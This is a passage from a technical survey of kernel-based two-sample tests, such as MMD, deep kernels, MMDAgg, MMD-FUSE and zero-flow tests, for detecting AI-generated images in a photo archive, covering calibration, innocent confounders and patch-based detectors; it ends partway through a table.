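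3. Compute T for the suspect batch. The p-value is the share of the 1,000 values that are larger.

The tester can do all the training before seeing the batch. The direction from the real distribution to the alternative doesn't depend on the contaminated share δ, so one trained kernel should work for every δ. Once the calibration scores are computed, testing another contributor's uploads only requires computing the similarities between that batch and the labelled images.

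Calibration on held-out real images estimates the distribution of T for clean batches directly, instead of shuffling labels between suspect and real images. It therefore lacks the exact guarantee of a permutation test, and the estimate's accuracy is limited by the quality of the held-out pool.

The size of the pool relative to the batch matters more than the number of draws, because draws from a small pool share many images and resemble one another too much. By a rough calculation with normal approximations, a nominal 5% test has these false-alarm rates:

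| Pool size | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 100 times the batch | 5.2% |
| 10 times the batch | 6.8% |
| 4 times the batch | 10% |

If the pool were no larger than the batch, all 1,000 draws would be identical and the calibration would be useless. A tester with few real photographs can instead shuffle the fixed scores of the batch and the pool, as in the logit test. Gerber and colleagues note that earlier work used permutation for efficiency, and say they chose their calibration because it is simple and works for every test they compared.

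The published formula also omits the ones that Phipson and Smyth recommend adding to the numerator and denominator. This hardly matters for a single batch, but an archive that tested 30,000 contributors would need the added ones and far more draws. After correcting for that many tests at the 5% level, a p-value has to fall below about 0.0000017, which takes some 600,000 draws. Physicists usually require an even smaller p-value, 0.000000287, to claim a discovery. For their physics experiment, Gerber and colleagues dropped the random draws and assumed that T follows a normal distribution.

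The held-out pool lets the tester reuse the images that trained the kernel as the labelled sets in the witness. Training images normally have to stay out of the test, but here any overfitting affects the clean calibration batches and a clean suspect batch alike. Gerber and colleagues found that this used the data more efficiently. Reuse fails with the threshold γ, which the tester computes from the labelled images. A trained kernel separates its own training images far better than new ones, so γ is set wrongly. In the physics experiment, reusing the images gave what Gerber and colleagues call "a very bad threshold".

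### The kernel test against its rivals

All the tests in the comparison score each image in the batch and average the scores. They differ in which score they use and how they learn it.

| Test | Score for each image | Training | Result on planted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep kernel | witness | power criterion | best |
| Scheffé's test | 1 if the classifier's output exceeds a cut-off, otherwise 0 | ordinary classifier training | behind the deep kernel |
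| Logit test | log-odds from the classifier | ordinary classifier training | weaker than Scheffé's test |
| Gaussian kernel on pixels | witness | power criterion, one bandwidth | also weaker than Scheffé's test |

The deep kernel multiplies two Gaussian similarities, one between features that a network extracts and one between the images after another network has adjusted them. The networks are small by current standards, with four convolutional layers and one layer that outputs 300 features. The classifiers use the same design with one more layer on top.

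Scheffé's test counts how many images in the batch the classifier flags. Gerber notes that reducing every observation to 0 or 1 makes a test robust but looks wasteful, which is why researchers first studied tests that keep the full score. He and his coauthors later proved that a count can be close to optimal if the classifier is well trained, so Scheffé's test probably came second here because of how the classifier was trained, not because the test uses a count.

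Gerber and colleagues used 1,920 images in each labelled set and plotted results for batches of about 50 to 350 images. At the 5% level, the deep kernel flagged contaminated batches more often than any other test at every batch size. It also had the lowest expected p-value, which is the average over contaminated batches (0.5 would mean that a test can't tell them from clean ones). The researchers trained ten models for each test and reported the mean and standard deviation, so the ranking doesn't depend on a single training run. Every test had a false-alarm rate close to 5% on clean batches, which suggests that the calibration pool was large enough.

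In another experiment they varied the sizes of the batch and the labelled sets separately, from 10 to 10,000 images, and measured the total error. The trade-off appeared again, although the theorem doesn't cover trained kernels and n now included the training images. Gerber reads the plots as showing that, for the same error, the batch can be made smaller when labelled images are unlimited than the labelled sets can when the batch is unlimited.

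### Why the kernel won here and the logit won on the digits

On the digits, the logit test of Cheng and Cloninger beat the kernel tests clearly. On CIFAR-10 the logit test was among the weakest.

Most of the reversal probably comes from the two experiments using different kernels. On the digits, the kernel compared raw pixels, while the classifier was a network. The pixel kernel with a tuned bandwidth did badly on CIFAR-10 as well. The best test there used a kernel on features from a network much like the classifier's, so both the kernel and the classifier could learn what to look for.

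This doesn't explain why the deep kernel beat a classifier with almost the same network. The form of the statistic can't be the reason, since Gerber and colleagues prove that the kernel f(x) × f(y) can reproduce any test that averages a score f. The difference must lie in how each test finds its score. Gerber and colleagues suggest that the kernel does better with little data because part of its optimisation has an exact solution. Once the network has produced its features, a formula gives the witness, whereas a classifier has to learn its final layer by gradient steps.

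Memorisation is another likely cause. The classifiers trained for 80 passes over the data, well past the point at which they fitted every training label. Two-thirds of the images labelled "alternative" are ordinary photographs, so fitting every label means memorising 1,280 arbitrary ones. A network trained this way may give a new photograph an extreme logit by chance, and a few extreme values can dominate an average over 64 images. Scheffé's test limits their effect by counting each image as 0 or 1. The kernel also limits it, because its similarities lie between 0 and 1 and the witness therefore lies between −1 and 1. This would explain why the logit test did worse than Scheffé's test here, the reverse of the bell curve result. But the digit classifier also trained for many passes on mostly mislabelled images and did well, so memorisation can't fully explain the result. Perhaps the digit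 fakes were easier to spot.

The comparison also wasn't quite even, because Gerber and colleagues tuned the learning rates of the kernel methods but kept an earlier paper's settings for the classifiers. Tuning the classifiers and stopping their training sooner might close some of the gap.

The physics experiment gives that idea some support. Its data are simulated particle collisions with 28 measurements each, some with a Higgs boson and some without. The training sets had up to 1.3 million collisions of each type, and training stopped when performance on held-out data no longer improved. Scheffé's test and the deep kernel performed about equally well once the kernel's scores were also thresholded to 0 or 1. Thresholding them did not improve results on CIFAR-10.

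### From one-third to one-twentieth

One-third is a large fake fraction, and the image experiment mostly used that value. For a smaller fraction one can extrapolate from the formula Gerber and colleagues use in the physics experiment:

strength of evidence ≈ δ × √m × s,

measured in standard errors, where s is the gap between the average fake and the average real score, in standard deviations of the real scores. To get the same strength at δ = 0.05 as at δ = 1/3, the batch has to be 44 times as large. A batch of 64 becomes one of about 2,800, and a batch of 256 becomes one of about 11,400, assuming that the scores stay as good. With a mixture as the labelled alternative they wouldn't, because a labelled set with only 5% fakes teaches the network much less.

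Detection is more likely with pure labelled examples. In the physics experiment, the batch held 1,000 background collisions and 100 with a Higgs boson, a share of 9%, and the best tests reached five standard errors. By the formula, s was about 1.7. With the same s, a test on a batch of 1,000 images would detect a 5% share of fakes with a power of roughly 80%, compared with only about 20% if s were 0.5. The value of s for photographs depends on the generator, and DDPM dates from 2020, so its results are a poor guide to current models.

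Fakes from a different generator are a worse problem for the test than fakes from a better one. The test measures how far a batch moves along the line from real photographs to the labelled fakes. Images from another model move the batch in a different direction, and the test counts only the part of that movement along the line, which is also why it can ignore a change of season. If the movement is at a right angle to the line, the test can't detect the fakes, however many there are or however bad they are. If the angle is wider, the fakes make the batch look cleaner than one with no fakes. Gerber and colleagues used DDPM for both the labelled and the planted fakes, so their results don't show how large the angles between real generators are.

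A tester who isn't sure of the generator could run this test and an ordinary two-sample test, each at the 2.5% level, and raise an alarm if either rejects. The overall false-alarm rate is then at most 5%. The ordinary test needs many more images, but with a suitable kernel it can detect any difference between the two distributions, given enough images.

The witness also scores every image in the batch, so it can rank them, but the CIFAR-10 experiment tested only whole batches and did not measure the precision of that ranking. As on the digits, a plain kernel witness ranks images by a smoothed difference between g and p, not by the ratio g/p. Labelled fakes make the estimate of that difference more accurate but don't change the order it implies. For ranking, a tester with pure fakes would do better to train an ordinary classifier to separate real images from fakes, because its ideal output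 ranks images by g/p.

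## Two sets of real photographs that tests tell apart: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1

CIFAR-10.1 is a well-studied example of real photographs that a two-sample test can tell apart from other real photographs. Benjamin Recht and colleagues published this set of 2,031 photographs in 2019 as a new test set for CIFAR-10. Researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 test images for years, so the classifiers might have adapted to those particular images. Recht's group therefore tried to collect new photographs of the same kind.

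Classifiers did much worse on the new photographs, but their accuracy fell by similar amounts, which adaptation probably wouldn't produce. Recht's group suspected that the new photographs followed a slightly different distribution. But when they trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart, its accuracy was not significantly better than guessing.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, repeated the comparison with more powerful tests and found strong evidence of a difference. The two distributions do differ, so the tests gave the correct result. But an archive that treated this result as evidence of generated images would be wrong, because both sets contain only real photographs.

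### The deep kernel and its safeguard

A Gaussian kernel depends only on the distance between two images, so it treats every region of image space alike. Liu and colleagues show why this is a weakness with a version of Blobs that has nine clusters, each stretched in a different direction in the suspect set. No single bandwidth suits all nine clusters. Their deep kernel can behave differently from place to place:

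k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) × κ₁(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] × κ₂(x, y).

Here φ is a neural network that turns an image into a list of features, κ₁ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, κ₂ is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. For photographs, φ is a five-layer network like the one in the experiment with planted diffusion images. Its design comes from a GAN's discriminator, which classifies images as real or generated.

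The safeguard consists of κ₂ and ε. Suppose the network gives a frog and a truck the same features by mistake. Without κ₂, the kernel would treat them as identical. With κ₂, their similarity can't exceed their similarity in pixels. The role of ε is clearer after multiplying out the brackets. Since MMD² is an average of kernel values, it splits in the same way as the kernel:

MMD² = (1 − ε) × MMD²(κ₁ × κ₂) + ε × MMD²(κ₂).

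The second term is above zero whenever p and q differ, because κ₂ is a Gaussian kernel. So the test will detect any difference given enough images, even if the trained network discards every useful feature. With a small ε it may need a great many images, so this safeguard helps mostly when samples are large.

Liu and colleagues train the network, ε and both bandwidths together to maximise the power criterion. They add a small constant to the variance in the criterion's denominator so that the ratio can't become extremely large when the variance is close to zero. They then freeze the kernel and run a permutation test on images not used in training.

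On this pair they trained on 1,000 images from each set and tested on 1,031, which used all of CIFAR-10.1. They repeated the procedure ten times, with these average results at the 5% level:

| Test | Power |
|---|---|
| Deep kernel | 74% |
| Classifier logit | 53% |
| Classifier accuracy | 45% |
| Gaussian kernel on pixels, tuned bandwidth | 32% |

The accuracy test has 45% power here, so it isn't surprising that Recht's group saw no significant difference in theirs. All ten repetitions divide the same 2,031 photographs between training and testing, so the table is less precise than it would be with ten independent repetitions.

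To find out why the deep kernel did better, Liu and colleagues tested several kernels with several training goals on four other datasets. Average power was 66% for the ordinary logit test and 70% for the same kind of score trained for power. A deep kernel on features from an ordinary classifier reached 60%, but training it for power raised that to 76%. So the kernel's form and the training goal both matter, and the deep kernel helped only when it was trained for power.

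Their theory also suggests that the best number of training images grows roughly as N^(3/4), where N is the total number of images, so larger collections should use a smaller share for training. If half is right for 2,000 images, about 28% would be right for 20,000.

Deep kernels may work less well if an archive's fakes come from several tools. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, trained a deep kernel on text from several language models. The power criterion rewards a kernel that makes all the suspect items look alike, which is hard when they come from different generators. The MMD estimate became very noisy and the test's power unstable. Removing the average similarity within the suspect set from the training goal fixed much of the problem, although the final test still included it.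 Their evidence is for text, and images may behave differently.

### The price of searching

Searching for a bandwidth on the tested images avoids giving up half of them for training, but it raises the false-alarm rate, as the example of thirty bandwidths showed. With only ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is already

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

The trouble comes from searching over bandwidths, not from any particular bandwidth. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) ran a kernel test at six bandwidths, and the false-alarm rate stayed near 5% at each.

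The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Ten tests at 0.5% each have a combined false-alarm rate of at most 5%, no matter how the tests depend on one another. But if only one of the ten bandwidths can detect the difference, and a one-sided normal test with that bandwidth would have 80% power at the 5% level, its power falls to 46% at the 0.5% level.

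The correction is also stricter than necessary, because neighbouring bandwidths give similar results. If all ten tests were identical, no correction would be needed.

### MMDAgg: many thresholds

MMDAgg, which Antonin Schrab and others developed, uses shuffling to measure how much the tests overlap. It works as follows:

1. Fix a list of bandwidths and give each one a weight, for instance 1/10 each.
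2. Shuffle the set labels many times and compute the MMD² at every bandwidth for each shuffle.
3. For a trial number u, set each bandwidth's threshold so that a share u × weight of its shuffled values exceed it.
4. On a second batch of shuffles, count how often at least one bandwidth exceeds its threshold. Choose the largest u for which this happens at most 5% of the time.
5. Raise an alarm if any bandwidth exceeds its threshold with the actual labels.

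Step 4 would give each of the ten bandwidths a level of about 0.51% if their test results were independent, almost the same as Bonferroni, and the full 5% if they were identical. Real bandwidths fall between these two cases. Because the calibration uses shuffling, the overall false-alarm rate stays at the chosen level for any sample size.

MMDAgg tests each bandwidth separately, so it can miss a difference that produces moderate evidence at several of them. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) combines the MMD values into a Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for their correlations, and reports higher power than MMDAgg for a range of differences.

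### MMD-FUSE: one combined statistic

*MMD-FUSE* (Biggs, Schrab and Gretton, 2023) also reduces the many values to one number. The obvious choice, the largest MMD² over all bandwidths, can lose a lot of power, although it keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% if the tester recomputes the maximum for every shuffle.

One reason is that MMD² has a different noise level at each bandwidth. For the small cluster hidden in the bell curve, chance fluctuations were more than three times as large at a bandwidth of 1 as at a bandwidth of 3. The wide kernel gave the clearest signal relative to its noise, but a plain maximum would mostly reflect the noise of the narrower kernel. The other reason is that a very flexible family of kernels can fit every shuffle of the labels almost perfectly, so the true labels no longer score much higher than the shuffled ones.

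MMD-FUSE therefore uses normalised values and replaces the maximum with a soft maximum:

FUSE = (1/λ) × log( average over kernels of exp(λ × MMD²) ),

where λ controls how closely the result follows the largest value. Take λ = 1 and three kernels. If their normalised values are 0, 1 and 3, the soft maximum is 2.07. If all three values are 3, it is 3. A plain maximum would be 3 in both cases, so the soft version gives more weight to evidence that several kernels share.

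Because the result is a single number, one permutation test calibrates it. Biggs and colleagues also note that the tester can choose the kernels using all the images, as long as the choice ignores which set each image came from. Shuffling the labels then leaves the kernels unchanged, so the exact guarantee still holds. This justifies the median rule, which uses only the pooled distances. It would also allow an archive to train an autoencoder on all its images and run the test on the autoencoder's features, without setting any images aside.

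Searching this way costs little. Schrab, in *MMD-FUSE*, a set of slides on the method, gives a condition under which the test misses a difference with probability at most β:

MMD² ≥ (C/n) × (1/β² + log(1/α) + KL),

where n is the size of the smaller set, α is the level, C is a constant, and KL measures how far the tester's initial weights are from the best ones. If one of r equally weighted kernels is the best, KL is log r. With β = 20% and α = 5%, searching ten kernels raises the required MMD² by only about 8%, and searching a hundred raises it by 16%.

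### Real photographs set off more alarms than generated ones

*Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* compares these methods on CIFAR-10.1 and on the output of four image generators trained on CIFAR-10. Its own test blends a reference image X and a suspect image Y in unequal proportions, with a coin flip deciding which gets the larger share. A neural network takes only the blend as input and predicts the difference Y − X. If the two sets have the same distribution, the same blend is equally likely to come from the pair with X and Y swapped, so the best prediction is zero. If the predictions on unseen pairs agree with the true differences more often than chance allows, the test reports that the distributions differ. The table shows power at the 5% level, in percent.

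| Test | CIFAR-10.1 (real) | ScoreSDE | Rectified flow | MeanFlow | StyleGAN-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-flow, trained for power | 99.5 | 32 | 40 | 60 | 36 |
| MMD-FUSE | 94 | 17 | 27 | 79 | 18 |
| MMDAgg | 86 | 15 | 15 | 75 | 22 |
| Deep kernel | 83 | 9 | 8 | 28 | 15 |
| Classifier logit | 43 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Classifier accuracy | 40 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 13 |

Every test flagged the real photographs in CIFAR-10.1 more often than any of the four generated sets. The comparison isn't quite fair, because CIFAR-10.1 has 2,031 images and each generated set had 1,000, but sample size probably explains only part of the gap. By the power formula for a fixed score, halving the number of images would lower the logit test's detection rate from 43% to about 27%, still about twice its best rate on a generated set.

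MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE beat the deep kernel in every column, probably in part because they use all the images for the test. The zero-flow test splits the data but still had the most power on CIFAR-10.1 and on three of the four generators. On CIFAR-10.1, the deep kernel's power (83%) is higher than Liu and colleagues reported and the logit test's (43%) is lower, so differences of ten points between papers are to be expected.

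### Other tests from 2025 and 2026

*Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) also uses blends, but doesn't train a network. It blends every reference image with every suspect image and adds random noise. The blends form two collections, one mostly reference and one mostly suspect. If p = q, the two collections have the same distribution, and a permutation test checks whether they do. The method runs the test at several noise levels and combines the results with a soft maximum, much like MMD-FUSE.

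With 200 MNIST digits in each sample, the test had 77% power on the third of five increasingly difficult alternatives, compared with 62% for MMD-FUSE, 59% for MMDAgg and 8% for a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth. On the hardest alternative, none of the four exceeded 13%. The experiments cover digits and Blobs. According to the paper, power can fall as the number of dimensions grows, so photographs may be harder.

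Speed matters when an archive tests many contributors. *Incomplete U-Statistics of Equireplicate Designs* (2025) calculates the MMD from a balanced subset of image pairs and sets the threshold with a formula instead of by shuffling. On CIFAR-10, this test ran about 1,000 times faster than the permutation version, with no evidence of lost power.

Wei and colleagues tried their method for sets of unequal size on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. Training and testing deep kernels with several CIFAR-10 images for every CIFAR-10.1 image gave more power than using equal numbers. The added power helps an auditor detect a small fraction of fakes, but it also makes the test more sensitive to differences that don't come from fakes.

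### When innocent differences hide the fakes

Let p′ be the distribution of the real photographs in the suspect set, which may differ from the reference distribution p. Then q = (1 − δ)p′ + δg, and

q − p = (p′ − p) + δ(g − p′).

The fake fraction δ multiplies only the second term, so at δ = 0.05, an innocent difference one-twentieth as large as the difference between real and generated images contributes as much as the fakes do. More data doesn't solve the problem, because a consistent test will flag any innocent difference, however small, if the sets are large enough.

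The auditor has to remove these differences beforehand or measure their effect:

| Difference | What it changes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Saving a JPEG discards fine detail, and more of it at low quality settings | Compare images with similar quality settings |
| Resizing | Each method smooths or sharpens edges differently | Start from the originals and resize both sets with the same program |
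| Class balance | One set has more of some species | Shuffle set labels only within each species |
| Camera | Sensor noise, colour and automatic sharpening | Use reference photographs from the same camera models |
| Date of collection | Season, plumage and newer phones | Test one trusted year against another |

Saving every image again at the same compression setting makes the sets more alike, but images that were already compressed keep traces of the first compression. Heavy compression might also remove a generator's fingerprint, so it is safer to select reference images with a matching compression history than to degrade every image.

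A difference in species proportions alone can easily cause an alarm. If owls make up 10% of 1,000 reference photographs and 15% of 1,000 suspect ones, the gap is 3.4 standard errors. Testing each species separately would avoid this, but ten tests at the 5% level would again give a 40% false-alarm rate. It is better to run one test and shuffle the "reference" and "suspect" labels only among photographs of the same species. The permutation guarantee then holds for the hypothesis that the two sets have the same distribution within every species, whatever the species proportions.

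Shuffling within groups also works for cameras if the files record the camera model. But it can't detect fakes in a group with no reference images. For example, if all the fakes lack camera data and every reference photograph has it, the shuffles never mix the two, so the fakes add nothing to the evidence.

The most trustworthy photographs are often the oldest, because they were taken before good image generators existed. A reference set built from them is older than the suspect set, and a test may detect that difference in age. An archive can measure this effect by testing photographs from two early years against each other. If those tests raise alarms much more often than 5% of the time, a similar alarm on recent uploads is weak evidence of fakes.

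### Testing real against real

Testing one random half of the reference set against the other checks the test's calibration, since about 5% of these tests should raise an alarm. It doesn't reveal differences unrelated to generated images, because both halves contain the same mixture of cameras and dates. To find those, the auditor needs real sets that differ in the way the suspect set might. *Failing Loudly* (2018) makes both comparisons on CIFAR-10, using a random split and the dataset's original split into training and test images. These control tests should use the same number of images as the audit, because a smaller test can miss a difference that the audit would detect.

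With enough trusted collections, the controls can also calibrate the test. Suppose an archive has one set of real photographs from each of 19 trusted contributors, all the same size as the suspect set, and measures the MMD between each of the 20 sets and a separate reference set. If the suspect contributor is honest and otherwise comparable to the other 19, the suspect set has a 5% chance of having the largest MMD. This calibration accounts for ordinary variation between contributors, but it lowers the test's power, because the fakes have to make the suspect set more unusual than all 19 trusted sets.

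Another option is to change the null hypothesis. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) tests whether two distributions are within a chosen distance of each other, instead of whether they are identical. An archive could set that distance using its real-against-real comparisons. It couldn't calibrate the test by ordinary shuffling, though, because shuffling shows how the statistic behaves when the distributions are identical, and this null hypothesis allows them to differ.

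## Recent generators: small sets of AI art, and patches within one picture

The tests on CIFAR-10 had to be trained on hundreds or thousands of small images. A tester can skip much of that work by using a network already trained on a huge collection of pictures. Two research groups have combined such networks with the MMD on larger images from newer generators. One tests a whole set of AI art against a whole set of human art, and the other scores single pictures. Neither mixes a small share of fakes into a set of real images, so neither measures how well an archive could detect such a mixture.

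### Ten pictures a side

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, came to the problem from copyright and patent law. Courts often have to decide whether new work is distinct from earlier work, and they usually do it by comparing pairs of works. Mukherjee and Chang propose a two-sample test instead:

1. CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with their captions, turns each picture into 1,024 numbers (its embedding).
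2. An algorithm called UMAP compresses these to 64 numbers, keeping similar pictures close together.
3. A Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth gives the unbiased MMD² estimate.
4. A permutation test with 500 shuffles gives the p-value, which has to fall below 1%.

Mukherjee and Chang took their pictures from AI-ArtBench, which contains 60,000 human artworks in ten styles and about 125,000 images that Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion generated from prompts based on those artworks. They drew 250 pictures per style from each of the three sources (human artists and the two models). The test distinguished human from generated art in all ten styles and detected no difference in any of the 30 control comparisons within a single source.

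They then made the sets smaller. Against Stable Diffusion, seven pictures a side were enough for 95% power in every style, and against Latent Diffusion it took between six and ten. An earlier version of the work, by Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Charting the Parrot's Song*, had reported 7 to 10 pictures on the same collection. (That version left the added ones out of the p-value formula, which is how it could report p < 0.0001 for digits from only 1,000 shuffles. The 2026 version corrects this.)

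These sample sizes are close to the smallest that a permutation test allows. With four pictures a side, as in the small bell-curve example, the MMD's p-value can't fall below 2/70, or 2.9%. With five a side the minimum is 2/252, or 0.8%, so a test at the 1% level can reject only if the actual split has the largest MMD. Even then, about four of 500 random shuffles reproduce that split, which puts the p-value almost exactly at 1%. With six a side the minimum is 0.2% and the problem disappears. This probably explains why a test of handwritten 0s against 7s had 68% power with five digits a side and 98% with six. The results are therefore mostly evidence that the two kinds of art hardly overlap in the embedding.

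### How human judges did

Mukherjee and Chang cite a finding by the compilers of AI-ArtBench that human judges told its generated images from human art with about 58% accuracy. They did not run a human study of their own. They call the contrast between the human result and their own test a "perceptual paradox".

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, who looked at one picture at a time, while the test pooled many and had a set of human art to compare against. If a judge were right 58% of the time on single pictures and made independent mistakes, a majority vote over ten pictures from one source would be right about 69% of the time, and over 100 pictures about 95% of the time. Pooling therefore accounts for part of the gap, though the test still does much better at ten pictures.

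### Better pictures, larger distances

Mukherjee and Chang also measured how far newer generators' images are from human art. They used models from one family so that differences in design would matter less. In a narrower comparison, they used 200 of Monet's water lily paintings and 200 imitations from each model.

| Generator | Release | MMD² from human art, ten styles pooled | MMD² from Monet's water lilies |
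|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Diffusion | December 2021 | 0.078 | 0.181 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | August 2022 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | July 2023 | 0.126 | 0.396 |
| FLUX | August 2024 | 0.167 | 0.545 |
| FLUX-Krea | July 2025 | 0.169 | 0.501 |

The distance grew while the pictures improved, but that doesn't mean individual fakes are getting easier to spot. Mukherjee and Chang observe that the later models tend towards photorealism, so their "paintings" often look like photographs or 3D renders. This takes them further from real paintings, but presumably closer to the contents of a photo archive. FLUX-Krea, which its developers tuned for artistic looks, came slightly nearer to Monet than plain FLUX did.

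All 1,000 imitations came from the same one-line prompt, so they may vary less than a series that Monet painted over decades, and that difference in variety would also contribute to the MMD. An archive has no control over the prompts its contributors used, so it can't expect distances like these.

The size of the MMD² also depends on the processing. For Stable Diffusion, the average within a style was 0.84 in the main analysis and 0.24 in a later one. This is probably because UMAP preserves neighbourhoods but not larger distances, and so tends to push separate groups further apart. Mukherjee and Chang point out that 0.84 is about the distance between Art Nouveau and Japanese ukiyo-e prints (0.86), whereas Impressionism and Realism are only 0.03 apart. But if UMAP pushes any two cleanly separated groups close to the maximum MMD², the similarity between 0.84 and 0.86 may show only that both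 pairs separate cleanly.

### What a pretrained encoder changes

The encoder is the network that turns pictures into numbers, and its main benefit is placing pictures with similar content close together. To check the method, Mukherjee and Chang tested one class of MNIST digits against another, once on the raw 784 pixels and once on 84 features from a small digit-recognition network. Each entry is the test's power at the 1% significance level.

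| Digits | Pixels, 6 a side | Pixels, 10 a side | Features, 6 a side | Features, 10 a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 7 | 93% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 3 against 5 | 22% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 against 9 | 8% | 37% | 99% | 100% |

The gain is large, but the network was trained on labels to separate these same classes. It was not trained to separate real digits from generated ones, and the experiment includes no generated digits.

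The bandwidth also matters less than for pixels. For 0s against 7s, halving or doubling the median bandwidth left the power between 98% and 100% with six digits in each sample. A kernel that compares only the average features did equally well, so these digits differ mainly by a shift in the mean, which is the easiest difference for a wide kernel to detect. When Radzikowski and Modrzejewski rotated image features instead of shifting them, the median rule failed at moderate sample sizes, so an encoder doesn't remove the bandwidth problem for subtler differences.

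The test can't use information that the encoder discards. Mukherjee and Chang prove that a Gaussian kernel on the embedding still detects every difference, provided that no two different images get the same embedding. They argue that such collisions are negligible because an embedding of 1,024 numbers allows more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different vectors. However, the kernel depends on distances, so two images with very close embeddings count as nearly identical. If the encoder shrinks a difference to almost nothing, the test needs an enormous sample to find it.

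Their own robustness check shows this happening. They added noise or a grid watermark to 200 digits and tested the altered digits against the originals. For a set and an exact copy of it, the unbiased estimate is

MMD² = −2(1 − a)/n,

where a is the average similarity between different images. With the median bandwidth, a is roughly 0.6, so 200 images give −0.004. The noisy digits scored between −0.004 and −0.005 at every noise level, even when the noise was as strong as the digit itself. To this encoder, which had trained on noisy digits, the noisy and clean versions were practically the same point.

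Mukherjee and Chang count this as a strength, since a scratched or watermarked file shouldn't cause a false alarm. For an archive it is also a weakness, because a generator's fingerprint can be a faint pattern over the whole picture, like the checkerboard that Lopez-Paz and Oquab's pixel tests detected. When Mukherjee and Chang used CLIP on art, strong noise triggered alarms in all three styles they tried, but watermarks never did. In the art check, each noisy picture's clean copy is in the other set, which makes the two sets more alike than two independent samples would be. This pushes the p-values towards 1, so a result of "not significant" is weaker evidence than usual.

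The measured distance varies about fivefold with the choice of encoder. Averaged over the ten styles, the MMD² between human art and Stable Diffusion images was 0.235 with CLIP, 0.145 with DreamSim (a network tuned to match human judgments of similarity), and 0.047 with the autoencoder that Stable Diffusion uses to generate its pictures. The test still rejected the null hypothesis in every style with all three encoders, using sets that were entirely human or entirely generated.

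### Why this doesn't carry over to a few planted fakes

Mukherjee and Chang prove that if an approximate encoder changes every similarity by at most ε, MMD² changes by at most 4ε. They call this reassuring because a 1% error changes MMD², which can range from 0 to 2, by at most 0.04. But when 5% of the set is fake, MMD² is 0.0025 times its value for an all-fake set. Even if that value is 0.84, MMD² is about 0.002, and the bound allows an error about 20 times as large.

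Testing sets of only ten pictures doesn't help either, because a random set of ten from an archive with 5% fakes contains no fakes 60% of the time.

Mukherjee and Chang run into the same limit when they ask whether a generator mostly copies its training images. They write its output as a mixture of new images and a small share ε of copies, and acknowledge that the MMD would stay high and not reveal the copies. They therefore searched for the human artwork nearest to each generated picture. The search flagged seven of 5,000 generated pictures, and none of them turned out to be a copy.

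Of the methods in their survey, Kernel-based Entropic Novelty (2024) comes closest to meeting an archive's needs. It identifies the kinds of image that are more common in a generator's output than in a reference set. It resembles the witness function in this respect, but it gives no p-value.

### Forty-nine squares and one score

An encoder that mostly captures a picture's subject is a poor starting point for judging whether a single picture is generated. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* demonstrates this with a classifier trained on whole-image features of 18,000 real cats and 18,000 generated dogs. Its performance dropped sharply on real dogs and generated cats, because it had largely learned to tell cats from dogs. A version that worked on small patches of each picture still performed well.

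Their method therefore scores patches before it compares pictures:

1. DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels, produces features for small patches of a 224 × 224 pixel picture. Pooling these gives 49 squares of 32 × 32 pixels, with 1,024 numbers each.
2. A small trainable network reduces each square to one number between −1 and 1, so a picture becomes a list of 49 numbers.
3. A Gaussian kernel compares two pictures by the distance between their lists. Training adjusts the small network and the bandwidth to maximise the power criterion on labelled real and generated images.
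4. The score of a new picture t is its MMD² from 3,000 real reference pictures.

With only one picture on one side, the biased MMD² formula reduces to

score(t) = R + 1 − 2 × average similarity of t to the reference pictures,

where R is the average similarity within the reference set. If R is 0.9, a typical photograph also has an average similarity of 0.9 and scores 0.1. A picture with an average similarity of 0.4 scores 1.1. Only the last term varies from picture to picture, so the ranking simply puts the pictures least like the real ones first. It is the reference half of the witness function. The fakes enter only through training, which teaches the small network what to measure.

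The researchers describe the method as comparing distributions of patches. In their formulas, however, the kernel compares each square of one picture with the square in the same position in another, so a picture's 49 squares together form a single data point. The MMD therefore compares 3,000 real pictures with a sample of one. This weakens their theoretical guarantee, in which the error shrinks like √(1/M + 1/N) for M reference pictures and N test pictures. With N = 1, this quantity doesn't approach zero however many references there are, so the case for the method rests on its benchmark results.

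The main benchmark measures AUROC, the chance that a random generated image scores higher than a random real one (50% is guessing). These are the averages over nine generators that imitate ImageNet, a large photo collection:

| Features | Ordinary classifier training | MMD training |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 90.1% | 86.5% |
| 49 squares | 93.2% | 95.7% |

So MMD training helped only when the features kept the squares separate. The 95.7% is the best of five training runs, which averaged 95.0%. A simpler rule that classifies each square and counts the votes reached 94.4% with its best cut-off, but fell to 86.7% with a bad one. The MMD is probably about half a point better than a well-tuned vote, and its more useful advantage is that it has no such cut-off to tune.

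### Generators outside the training data

Most detectors for single images are supervised, meaning they are trained on labelled real and generated pictures. They are often nearly perfect on pictures from the generator used in training and close to chance on pictures from others, as the GenImage benchmark shows. The table gives accuracy in percent for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4. ResNet-50 is a standard image classifier, DIRE checks how well a diffusion model can reconstruct the picture, FatFormer adapts CLIP, and F-ConV, from 2025, models the distribution of natural images.

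| Detector | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Midjourney | ADM | BigGAN | Average of eight generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.9 | 54.9 | 53.5 | 52.0 | 72.1 |
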